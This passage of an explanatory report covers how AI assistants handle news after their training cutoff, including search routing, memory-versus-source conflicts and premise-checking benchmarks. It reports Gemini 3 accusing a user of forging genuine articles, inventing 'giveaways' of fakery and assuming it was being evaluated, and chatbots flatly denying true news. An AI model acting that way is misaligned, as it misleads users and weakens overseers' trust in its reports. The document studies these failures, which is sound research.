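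A model's statement that it has no record of an event can also be wrong, perhaps because the model has learned to decline questions about anything after a certain date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave October 2023 as its cutoff, as OpenAI's documentation did, and denied knowledge of any event from November 2023 onward. An example in the paper suggests that a model's knowledge can run up to a few months past the stated date. A correct answer isn't proof of a record either. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, one model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. They attribute these to lucky guesses or scoring errors, and point out that a question about who won a tennis semi-final has only two possible answers.

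A model also has to account for the time that has passed since its training cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes an indirect way to find out which year a model treats as current, by asking it for the latest instance of a recurring event, such as the Winter Olympics. An answer of PyeongChang fits a year between 2018 and 2021. The researchers also looked at grammatical tense. The past tense dominated for all events, with no clear change toward the cutoff, whereas one might expect more present and future tense near that date if the model treated its cutoff as the present.

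Telling a model the date can change how often it claims to know something with little effect on how often it is right. Qian and colleagues added an instruction to some prompts to answer as if it were the last day of the month before the figure in question. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39 to 1 percent, while its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 percent. Llama's claims fell from 63 percent to zero, but DeepSeek's rose from 37 to 46 percent. These dates were all in the model's past or close to the event, so the test doesn't show how a model responds when it is told that the present is a year later than its training data suggests.

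### Judging claims about events past the cutoff

A model with no record of an event can still have reasons to doubt a claim about it. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for its reasons. They wanted to know whether teaching a model the persuasion techniques used in misinformation would help it judge unfamiliar claims, so they first had to find claims it had little information about.

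They began with 20 topics tied to developments after GPT-4o-mini's October 2023 cutoff. For each, they asked the model when the event took place, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event, and what specific facts it could recall. The model placed eight of the events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, after its cutoff and reported no reliable knowledge of them, with the lowest confidence on a five-point scale. It reported reliable knowledge of the other twelve, with a confidence of 4.

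Many of those twelve were long-running subjects such as climate change, COVID-19 and 5G, so the model's records covered the subjects but not the latest developments. A model that can't separate the two may treat a new event as covered because the subject is. The opposite error can also happen. GPT-4o-mini reported no reliable knowledge of Project 2025, a policy plan for a conservative US administration, although the Heritage Foundation had launched it in 2022, before the cutoff. The year in the name may have caused the error, but that is a guess.

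The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini 800 false claims that another AI model had written about the eight events. GPT-4o-mini had to judge each claim true, false or uncertain and name the basis for its verdict.

| Basis that the model named | Claims | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 | 2.31 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 | 4.36 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 | Not reported |
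| Specific facts from training | 1 | Not reported |

The model reported no reliable basis for half of the claims, and its confidence was much lower for those. It cited specific facts only once. For 46 percent, it relied on general knowledge, which can be a good reason to reject a claim. The researchers give the example of a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips, which people can doubt without a report from the 2024 meeting. Like the claim about the split Moon, it has a very low prior probability. The model reported no reliable basis for only 17 percent of claims about that meeting, compared with 55 to 63 percent for the Olympics, the bridge and two other topics.

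General knowledge is a weaker guide when a claim is only surprising. Guo and colleagues tested only false claims in this stage, so their figures can't show how often the model would cite general knowledge just as confidently to reject a true report. The paper also doesn't report how often the model gave each verdict.

A second experiment did include true claims. GPT-4o-mini rated how believable claims were on a scale from 1 to 7, answering as 50 simulated US adults. Without any advice, it gave an average rating of 4.03 to 40 true claims about the eight events and 3.75 to the false claims for which it had reported no reliable basis. It hardly distinguished the two groups, and both averages were close to the midpoint of 4. A model asked for a rating can thus give an answer close to "I cannot tell" when it might flatly deny the same claim in conversation. However, these ratings may partly reflect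 the people it was simulating, and an average near the midpoint can hide strong ratings in both directions.

Advice about manipulation helped GPT-4o-mini but made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at telling true claims from false ones. When the researchers described common persuasion techniques to Gemini, its rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims with no reliable basis stayed at 4.38. When they added a reminder that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false, its rating of true claims rose to 5.40 and its rating of the false ones fell to 3.44. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cutoff is January 2025, after most of the events, so its results are less clearly about news past the cutoff.

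Fact-checking tests point to the same weakness in models that work from memory. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models performed much worse on claims from 2025 than on claims from before 2024. In one of its cases, a model with web search found reliable evidence and correctly refuted a claim.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejected the premise that it was 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to the model a day before its release on 18 November. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first.

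Karpathy wrote that the model kept inventing reasons why he must be playing a trick on it. When he gave it articles and images from 2025, it accused him of faking them with generative AI. It claimed that genuine Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and listed the supposed "dead giveaways". When he showed it Google image search results, it pointed to small details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

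Gemini's training data could not have contained any record of November 2025, so the missing record was no evidence about the date. Months pass between a model's cutoff and its release, which was also a strong reason to expect a date later than the cutoff.

The formula also shows how a model can reject good evidence if its starting probability is too low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an article about an event is 20 times likelier to exist if the event is real. After reading the article, a model that starts at 50 percent should move to about 95 percent, but one that wrongly starts at 1 percent reaches only about 17 percent. A second, independent article would bring it to about 80 percent. But if the model treats forgery by the user as likely, a second article adds little, since a person who can forge one can forge several. Search results are harder for a user to forge, which may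 be why Gemini accepted them but not the articles. The model's reports of signs of forgery are harder to excuse, because the material was genuine.

This was one conversation, and Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) mentions similar problems reported by people on X, who had tried to convince language models of basic facts, such as who held political office.

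The most detailed account is *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* by Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI. She reports that the model often assumed it was being tested when it wasn't. She asked it to edit an issue of her newsletter, and she then read Google's summary of its reasoning. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model treated that as a future date and her reporting as "a purely fictional scenario". It also doubted that GPT-5 was a real model. None of this appeared in the edits it returned.

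Blair also asked the model how likely it was to be in a test or a simulation. The model often put the chance of a simulated environment above 99 percent. After an ordinary coding task, it put the chance that it was being evaluated at anywhere from 10 to 65 percent. These numbers may not reflect anything stable in the model, since asking about tests could itself raise the suspicion. But a model that thinks a question is a test has reason to give the question little weight as evidence, as in the example of users who set traps. If the model also treats the current date as fictional, it misjudges the chance of a record too.

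The problem persisted in February 2026. One user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War and got the right answer, Pete Hegseth. However, the reasoning summary described 2026 news items about a second Trump term as suggesting "alternate reality or satire". On another question, the model concluded that its search results were "almost certainly simulated". The user found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the suspicion didn't usually lead it to reject something true. Still, these examples show that turning on search, which ended Karpathy's argument, doesn't always remove the doubt.

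The explanations for this behavior are conjecture. Blair speculates that Google trained the model too heavily on evaluations, which taught it to expect them everywhere. Her evidence for this training is that the model could reproduce the "canary string" of BIG-bench, a collection of test tasks. A canary string is a unique piece of text that test authors put in their files so that developers can keep those files out of training data. The string also appears on web pages that merely discuss it, so reproducing it doesn't prove that the model trained on the tests, let alone that such training made it suspicious.

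Another user wondered whether the suspicion was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text given to the model. Such attacks sometimes rely on strange claims about the model's situation, and a model trained to reject them might also reject a surprising but correct date. The training text could also contribute. All of Gemini's training text about November 2025 was written before that month and consisted of plans, forecasts and fiction, so the model might have learned to associate any account of the month with invention. But the same is true of every language model and the months after its cutoff, so this can't explain on its own why so many of these reports concern Gemini.

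## How an assistant decides to search and weighs what it finds

Karpathy had to turn on Gemini's search tool himself. Most consumer assistants decide automatically whether to search. That decision is the first of several steps in answering a question about the news with up-to-date information, and any of them can fail.

### From question to answer

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
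| Deciding | A separate program (a router) or the model itself decides whether to search | The assistant answers from memory about an event that its memory can't cover |
| Writing queries | The model turns the question into one or more searches | The queries repeat the model's own mistaken assumption |
| Retrieving | A search engine returns a ranked list of pages | The list lacks the right page or ranks it low |
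| Reading | The assistant opens some pages and passes their text to the model | The right page stays unopened, or the key passage gets cut |
| Reconciling | The model compares the text with its memory | The model keeps an outdated belief or follows a wrong page |
| Answering | The model writes its reply | The assistant uses up its allowed searches and returns nothing |

People usually type a few keywords into a search engine. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) explains that a language model can split a long question into several searches. The model often sends these to an existing search engine, and the assistant may then reorder the results, for example to favor trusted sites. Users see a finished answer instead of a list of links, so they are less likely to notice when it relies on poor sources.

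A model's prior beliefs can shape its queries. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) distinguishes assistants that find an answer by following what they read from those that guess an answer from memory and search mainly to confirm it. With Wired's question, the first kind might search for "Maduro captured" and the second for "Maduro capture hoax". The second search could bring up articles about fake pictures of the capture, which a model could misread as evidence that the capture itself was fake.

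A model may not open the right page even when its search finds it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested two search agents, which are models that can run several searches and open pages before they answer. The agents, built on Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and each search listed five results with a title and a short preview. Without help, the agents had a page with the answer in their results in 31 to 44 percent of runs. When the researchers put such a page at the top of the first list in every run, the agents still opened a page with the answer in only 36 to 46 percent of runs.

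Putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation helped much more. It raised accuracy by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron, compared with an uninformative passage. But in 19 of 51 such runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer, although it had the passage from the start. These results come from about 25 difficult questions, and big news is easier to find. An assistant could have confirmed Maduro's capture from a headline or preview without opening the page.

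The order in which an agent finds evidence can also affect its answer. In tests with invented documents, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that early evidence seemed to sway final answers more when agents had to search for it than when they received everything at once. Opening more of the evidence against an answer did not necessarily make the final answer more accurate. This could be a problem on the morning of a major event, when the first pages an assistant finds may well predate it.

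### When assistants search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, measured the decision to search directly. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. They believed these dates were later than the cutoffs of all the models they tested. Another 200 questions covered general knowledge, such as which agreement regulates trade in conventional arms. The models could use their makers' own search tools, and every question included the option "Not enough information to answer".

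| Model | Searched on general questions | Searched on news questions | News questions with a time word | News questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

All three models searched less without time words such as "recent", "latest" or a year like 2025, and Mistral Small almost stopped searching. Wired's question contained no date or word like "recently", so it lacked the most obvious sign that it needed a search. People who ask about the day's biggest story seldom mention the date, because they assume everyone knows when it happened.

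A model can also indicate that it lacks an answer and still not search for one. Mistral Small did not search on 152 news questions, and it chose "Not enough information" for 90 of them. It searched on 39 questions and answered 38 of them correctly.

The comparison between models is rough. Most models received instructions to search only for current information or obscure facts, but a programming error kept these instructions from GPT-5 mini. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash but could not reliably tell when either had searched. They ran each question once. Because they used the developers' programming interfaces, the rates may differ in consumer apps such as ChatGPT.

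Searching every time would have drawbacks beyond the cost. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) examines needless searches, including those on questions with false premises, and warns that noisy or irrelevant results can lead a model to answer a question it should have declined.

### How a premise can suppress its own check

A developer who wants to avoid both missed and needless searches could use a simple rule:

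**Search if: chance that the answer from memory is wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a search**

Suppose, as an invented example, that a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as having to search. The assistant should then search whenever its answer from memory has more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. This assumes the search would correct the error.

In the example of the minister, a model that treats its memory as complete estimates only a 1 percent chance that "She didn't resign" is wrong, so it gives that answer without searching. A model that allows for its training cutoff puts the chance at about 50 percent and searches.

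The first model's mistake thus produces the false denial and also prevents the search that would have exposed it. The problem is worst for surprising events, because a low prior probability makes the denial look even safer. At a 1 percent chance of error, the first model would search only if a wrong answer were more than 100 times as bad as having to search. A router can avoid this by checking whether the event could have happened after the cutoff, regardless of how likely the event seems.

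Real routing systems may not calculate anything like this. A model could learn the same habit from examples in which the right response to a strange question was to correct the user without searching. ChatGPT's flat denial on 3 January fits this explanation, but OpenAI has not disclosed what happened inside the system, so this remains a hypothesis.

### The Tow Center's repeat test

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT Wired's question again on 5 January 2026, two days after the raid. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. In its article for Columbia Journalism Review, the center argued that OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. If the model's memory was the same on both days, outdated memory alone could not explain the denial. The center blamed "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools".

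The argument that memory isn't the whole explanation is convincing, but the evidence for inconsistent search decisions is weaker. Coverage of the capture grew enormously between the two tests, so a router that considers trending topics could have followed the same rule on both days and reached different decisions. OpenAI may also have patched the answer by then, as Marcus suspected. One answer on each day can't distinguish between these possibilities. An evaluator would have to ask the same question many times within a short period and see whether the assistant searched on some attempts but not others. The mixed reports from users on 3 January are only anecdotal evidence of inconsistency.

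Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer explained the denial to Wired by saying that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud". Columbia Journalism Review takes this to mean that the question's wording or context led the service to use less computing power on it, so the answer could have come from old data.

The label applied to the question Wired typed in. Perplexity did not say it had judged the news reports of Maduro's capture fraudulent. The label is easy to mistake for a judgment about the news because Perplexity also answered that claims of a capture probably came from misinformation, but labeling a question is not evidence about whether the news is true.

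Dwyer's statement leaves open what triggered the flag. If the claim that US forces had captured a president made the question look suspicious, the claim itself kept Perplexity from checking it. If something else triggered the flag, such as traffic that resembled an automated program's, the claim played no part. In either case, the flag explains only why Perplexity put little effort into the answer. A cheaper model with old data could still have replied that it could not confirm the capture.

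### When memory and sources disagree

The text an assistant retrieves may contradict the model's memory. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two other kinds: retrieved texts can contradict each other, and a model's memory can contradict itself, so that its answer changes with the wording of the question.

Early studies found that models often follow a text they are given, even when it contradicts their memory. Xie and colleagues, in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), reported that models readily accepted a coherent text of this kind, but tended to side with their memory when they also received text that agreed with it. *ClashEval* (2024) altered facts in documents and found that models replaced their own correct answer with the altered one more than 60 percent of the time, though less often when the altered fact was far from the truth.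 The models in both studies are long out of date.

*Task Matters* (2025) also found that, in tasks that called for the model's own knowledge, the model relied more on its memory when a supplied passage was less plausible. This protects users when a page contains an absurd error. But it would also make the model resist a true report of an astonishing event that happened after the model's training data ends, because such a report can look just as implausible.

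*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also finds that a model is more likely to resist new information when it contradicts a fact that appeared often and consistently in training. Maduro had led Venezuela since 2013, so years of training text named him as president. By this account, a single news report would be unlikely to override that.

One experiment separates the influence of memory from a failure to understand the evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave AI agents scientific data that the researchers had reversed to point to a different answer. The agents followed the reversed data in 58 percent of runs. They followed it in 93 percent when the researchers hid the names of the genes involved, so that the agents could not connect the data with what they had learned about those genes. The agents could evidently read the data but had often relied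 on memory instead. Hiding the names also removed other clues, so memory may not account for the whole difference. The agents' resistance was also partly justified, because the reversed data were false.

Pagadala and colleagues tested the more common case, where the source is right and the model's memory is wrong. They gave each of four models questions it had already answered wrongly from memory, along with passages from relevant documents. At least one passage contained the correct answer. In some conversations they also included the model's wrong answer, either as its earlier reply ("The answer is ...") or as the claim of a user who was certain of it and asked for confirmation.

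| Model | Correct with the passages alone | Correct after its own confident wrong answer | Correct when a user insisted on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 93% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 73% | 57% | 40% |

Three of the four models nearly always corrected themselves when they had the right text and no one was pressing them. Nemotron did much worse, and its accuracy fell by 16 points when the conversation already contained its own wrong answer. Users who showed ChatGPT news stories after it had denied the capture were in a similar situation. With some models, starting a new conversation might work better than arguing. gpt-oss responded differently to an insisting user, declining to answer more often than it agreed.

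These rates probably overstate how well the models handle surprising news. The questions concerned obscure facts that take several steps to work out, so the wrong answers from memory were mostly guesses, which are easier to correct than a firmly learned answer about, say, who governs a country.

A model that always followed its sources would repeat their errors. In *DeepStress* (2026), researchers gave search agents only documents with incorrect information, and the agents still correctly answered many questions from HotpotQA, an older test. The researchers concluded that the agents could answer these from memory. Memory can therefore protect users from wrong pages, including pages planted to mislead assistants, but not for events after the model's training cutoff.

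A model may have no simple internal switch between relying on its memory and relying on supplied text. *Memory vs. Context?* describes earlier attempts to find the parts of a model, called attention heads, that favor one or the other. Some heads changed roles when the conflict between memory and text changed slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably steer a model toward either source.

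### Out-of-date answers in a large news test

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of how consumer assistants handle the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. All four assistants could search the web, and each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

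In the EBU's study of four AI assistants, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Problems with sources were the most common, at 31 percent. Another measure, significant problems with accuracy, applied to 20 percent of answers overall and to between 18 and 22 percent for each assistant. This measure covers every kind of factual error, from altered quotations to wrong dates, so it isn't a rate of out-of-date answers, although the EBU lists outdated information among the most common problems.

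An assistant can find the correct information and still answer incorrectly. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death, so the system had evidently obtained the new information, but the model did not infer that he was no longer pope. That same month, Gemini similarly described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility while citing a White House page that had the correct information.

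In other cases the error came from outdated information. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, it gave the 2024 results and missed an election held the previous month. The question contained no date, so the assistant had to work out that "the legislative elections" meant the latest ones.

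The study also found that Gemini had wrongly rejected a true premise, much as ChatGPT did seven months later. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea "a misconception", suggested that science fiction films or misinformation had confused the user, and cited no sources. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had in fact spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. Gemini gave the Finnish broadcaster Yle a very similar answer. The knowledge cutoff does not explain this error well, because more than half of their stay came before the January 2025 cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in use. However, only 16 percent of all answers to this question had a significant problem other than sourcing, one of the lowest rates in the study.

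The assistants also refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5 percent, including extra questions that some broadcasters had added. In the BBC's first round, in December 2024, the refusal rate was 3 percent. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent.

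The organizers had to choose the questions well in advance, so the test contained fewer fast-moving stories than people ask about in practice, which probably made it easier. But the raters worked for news organizations that compete with these assistants for audiences, and they may have judged strictly. The models are also several generations old. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish repetition, presented in January 2026, produced similar results. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

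### Who is to blame for the denials

Wired described the false answers about Maduro as "expected behavior" because a model's training data stop at its cutoff. That is a fair explanation for a model without search, but it doesn't explain why two products with search denied the capture while two others confirmed it. Even without search, a model doesn't have to deny what it has no record of. When Pathirage and Srijomkwan removed the search tools, their five models chose "Not enough information" for between 43 and 77 percent of the news questions. The models probably chose that answer more readily than they would in an ordinary conversation because it was listed as an option.

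The Tow Center called the failure a "product defect". OpenAI promises in its marketing that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask". Users can neither see nor control the signals that determine whether ChatGPT searches, so the center objected to making them responsible for anticipating the failure. This is the best supported of the three views, because rival products managed the same task on the same morning. It is too narrow if the defect includes only the failure to start a search, because in Republic World's test ChatGPT also cast doubt on the reports it had found.

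Marcus blames the technology itself. He argues that language models lack "stable, revisable world models" and that companies have merely added everything else on top. The experiment with reversed data and Copilot's answer about the pope give his argument some support, because the models had the relevant information but didn't revise what they had learned. But Claude and Gemini run on the same kind of technology, and three of the four models that Pagadala and colleagues tested almost always revised a wrong answer when they had the right passages. The technology makes these errors possible, but how often users encounter them depends heavily on how a company decides when to search and what its model does with the results.

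## Premise checking and the rejection of true premises

An assistant can check what a question takes for granted before answering it. Researchers have worked on methods for this since at least 2021, mostly with facts that don't change from day to day. These methods catch many false premises, but in recent tests they also led models to reject a large share of true ones, which is the mistake ChatGPT made about Maduro's capture.

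### Extracting and checking premises

In the usual version of the task, a model receives a question that may contain a false premise. It should correct any false premise and otherwise answer the question. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues proposed the most common method in 2021, in a paper named after the question "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes the method's three steps.

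The model first lists the question's premises. For Wired's question, these might be that Maduro led Venezuela, that the United States invaded Venezuela and that it captured Maduro. A checker, which can be the same model or a separate one, then labels each premise true or false, usually with documents to consult. Finally, the model answers the question if every premise was labeled true, or corrects any premise labeled false.

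An assistant may correct a question if it rejects even one premise, so the risk of a mistaken correction rises with the number of premises. If a checker wrongly rejected one in ten true premises, and its errors were independent, it would object to 27 percent of questions with three true premises (1 − 0.9³). A disputed word such as "invaded" could also lead it to object to a question whose main premise is true.

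### How the benchmarks developed

The first widely used tests consisted of questions with obviously false premises. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) reports that earlier language models struggled with the questions in FalseQA, a 2023 collection by Hu and colleagues, but that recent models handle them easily. Later collections used real questions or premises that were less obviously false.

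| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA (2023) | Simple questions with obvious errors | "How many eyes does the sun have?" |
| CREPE (2023) | Posts on Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum | "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" |
| (QA)² (2023) | Real search engine queries | "When is Steven Universe Season 5 coming to Hulu?" |
| Syn-QA² (2024) | Facts from the database Wikidata with the names swapped | "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" |

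CREPE is limited mostly to science and technology. Shafiei and colleagues wanted premises that stay false, and they object that some in (QA)² can become true later, for example, that a television season is on a streaming service it hasn't reached yet. Such changes are normal for questions about current events, and a benchmark can handle them by dating each label.

In MultiHoax, their own benchmark, finding the false premise takes an extra reasoning step. One question asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the 125 kg freestyle class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. A model has to work out that these were the 2016 Games in Rio and then recognize that no Iranian won that class. Each of the 700 questions has a false premise and offers three plausible names or facts, along with "I do not know". That last option is always correct, so a model that chose it every time would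 get full marks.

*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) includes 51 deliberately misleading questions about Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92 percent of the false premises, GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted between 18 and 25 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86 percent. These results don't show how often the stricter models would challenge a correct statement about Islamic law, and any test made up only of false premises has the same limitation.

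### What reasoning changes

In a May 2026 study, Sathyanathan and colleagues tested models on both true and false claims, with reasoning on and off or set to higher and lower levels. Overall accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher with more reasoning, but the models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of false claims. The separate results for true and false claims are more informative than overall accuracy.

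| Model | True claims, less reasoning | True claims, more reasoning | False claims, less reasoning | False claims, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% | 75% | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 77% | 70% | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80% | 77% | 60% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74% | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 83% | 72% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 86% | 69% | 74% |

With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen model rejected more claims, both true and false. It handled 12 percent more of the false claims correctly and 7 percent fewer of the true ones. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, so a model can catch more false claims without becoming less accurate on true ones.

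Reasoning also made the models take sides more often, whether they were right or wrong. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two reasoning models had supported a false claim. In 57 percent of these, the model had expressed uncertainty in its intermediate reasoning. A user who sees only the final answer may get no sign of that doubt.

### The trade-off that Wang, Shwartz and Gonen measured

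Wang and colleagues tested whether methods that catch false premises also reject true ones. They used CREPE, (QA)², the simpler questions from Syn-QA², and Cancer-Myth, a set of patient questions about cancer that a language model generated and physicians verified. All four include questions with true premises. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Olmo families.

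The baseline was plain answering, in which the model gets the question with no mention of false premises. The researchers compared it with several kinds of intervention:

- A system prompt tells the model to look for errors in the question first.
- The model first decides, yes or no, whether the question contains a false assumption, and then replies accordingly.
- The model extracts the premises and has each one checked, in three variants of the method.
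- A program called GEPA rewrites the system prompt repeatedly to improve the scores, using either false-premise questions alone or both kinds.
- The developer changes the model itself, by further training or by switching off some of its internal components.

Most methods were also tested with different amounts of evidence. The model received either no documents, the four most relevant passages, or all the passages collected for the question. Gemini could also search the web in some runs.

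Gemini 3 Flash then scored every answer from 1 to 5. For a false premise, 5 meant a clear and accurate correction, and 1 meant the answer ignored or reinforced the error. For a true premise, 5 meant a normal answer, and 1 meant the answer wrongly called the premise false. Gemini was also one of the models under test, but its scores agreed well with those of three graduate students on a sample from three of the benchmarks.

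Gemini's results on Cancer-Myth without documents show the trade-off most clearly. The table gives the share of answers with the top score.

| Method | Corrected a false premise | Answered normally when the premise was true |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 29% | 100% |
| Instruction to look for errors | 54% | 55% |
| Extract and check | 57% | 63% |
| Yes-or-no check first | 92% | 5% |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 97% | 21% |
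| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 50% | 96% |

Plain answering missed most of the cancer myths but never objected to a sound question. The prompt tuned only on false premises corrected nearly all the myths but answered only about one in five sound questions normally. A prompt tuned on both true and false premises answered most sound questions normally and still corrected far more myths than plain answering.

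The researchers trained Qwen further on Cancer-Myth's false-premise questions, but they took the true-premise examples from a general science collection because Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its true-premise questions. Afterward, the model rejected every true premise in the cancer test. It may simply have learned to respond to questions about cancer with a correction.

To estimate what each method would do for ordinary users, Wang and colleagues weighted the scores by how often people ask each kind of question. They put the base rate, the share of questions with a false premise, at 13 percent:

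**Expected score = 0.13 × average score on false premises + 0.87 × average score on true premises**

Based on the published distribution of scores, plain answering on Cancer-Myth averages about 2.2 on false premises and 5.0 on true ones, for an expected score of 4.6. The prompt tuned on false premises averages 4.9 and 2.6, for an expected score of 2.9. The tuned prompt gains 2.7 points on each false premise and loses 2.4 on each true one, but it scores lower overall because true premises are almost seven times as common. It would score higher than plain answering only if at least 47 percent of questions had a false premise.

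By this measure, plain answering was the best method on all four benchmarks when scores were averaged over the different amounts of evidence. The detailed results include exceptions, such as Syn-QA² without documents, where PreWoMe, a variant of extract-and-check, improved Gemma's scores on both kinds of question.

The ranking also gives both errors equal weight. On Cancer-Myth, the tuned prompt would rank higher if endorsing a myth were about six times as harmful as objecting to a sound question. That is quite possible for someone making decisions about cancer treatment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that patients may also have false beliefs more often than the average user. The result is therefore a better argument against premise checking in general conversation than in medicine.

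Another drawback for questions about the news is that the scale never favors "I cannot tell" over the likelier guess, even before reliable reports exist. An answer that expresses doubt and calls for verification scores 3, whether the premise is true or false. A model that is 60 percent sure a premise is false can expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4 points, for rejecting it. At 50 percent, guessing and admitting doubt have the same expected score.

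### Why checkers reject true premises

To find out which step fails, the researchers skipped extraction and gave the checkers correctly worded premises. On Syn-QA², each checker judged 300 false premises and 300 true ones.

| Checker | Evidence | False premises rejected | True premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 98% | 9% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | Four passages | 95% | 44% |
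| Llama 3 8B | All passages | 99% | 13% |
| MiniCheck | Four passages | 97% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Four passages | 95% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Four passages, with reasoning | 96% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Web search | 94% | 76% |

A checker that labeled everything false would reject all of the false premises and accept none of the true ones. Gemma came close to doing this. Even MiniCheck, a model built to check statements against documents, rejected most of the true premises. On Cancer-Myth, Gemini with web search rejected 96 percent of the false premises but accepted only 31 percent of the true ones.

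Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject premises they can't verify. The study's instructions make this more likely because they allow only the answers "true" and "false", so a checker has to choose one even when the evidence is inconclusive. Choosing "false" in that case amounts to making the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not known to be true as false. A third label, "not established", would at least separate unproven premises from refuted ones, but the study didn't test it.

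The effect of documents fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Four relevant passages nearly doubled the share of true premises that Llama accepted. When Llama received all the passages, it accepted a smaller share than it did with none, perhaps because the useful text was harder to find. Gemini did better without the supplied passages than with them. Its training data may have already included many of the facts, and it may have rejected them when they were missing from the passages.

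With web search, Gemini accepted only seven more true premises out of 300 than it did with no documents, and on Cancer-Myth it accepted two fewer out of 116. Wang and colleagues call the improvement from search substantial, which is fair in comparison with the supplied passages. A checker with access to search may still miss the relevant page or reject a premise that the page supports.

### An instruction to doubt

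Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found a similar problem when there was no separate checker. He gave two small models 120 questions from CREPE with false premises and 120 with sound ones. Under an ordinary prompt, neither model explicitly challenged any premise. He then instructed the models to point out any false assumption in a question instead of answering it.

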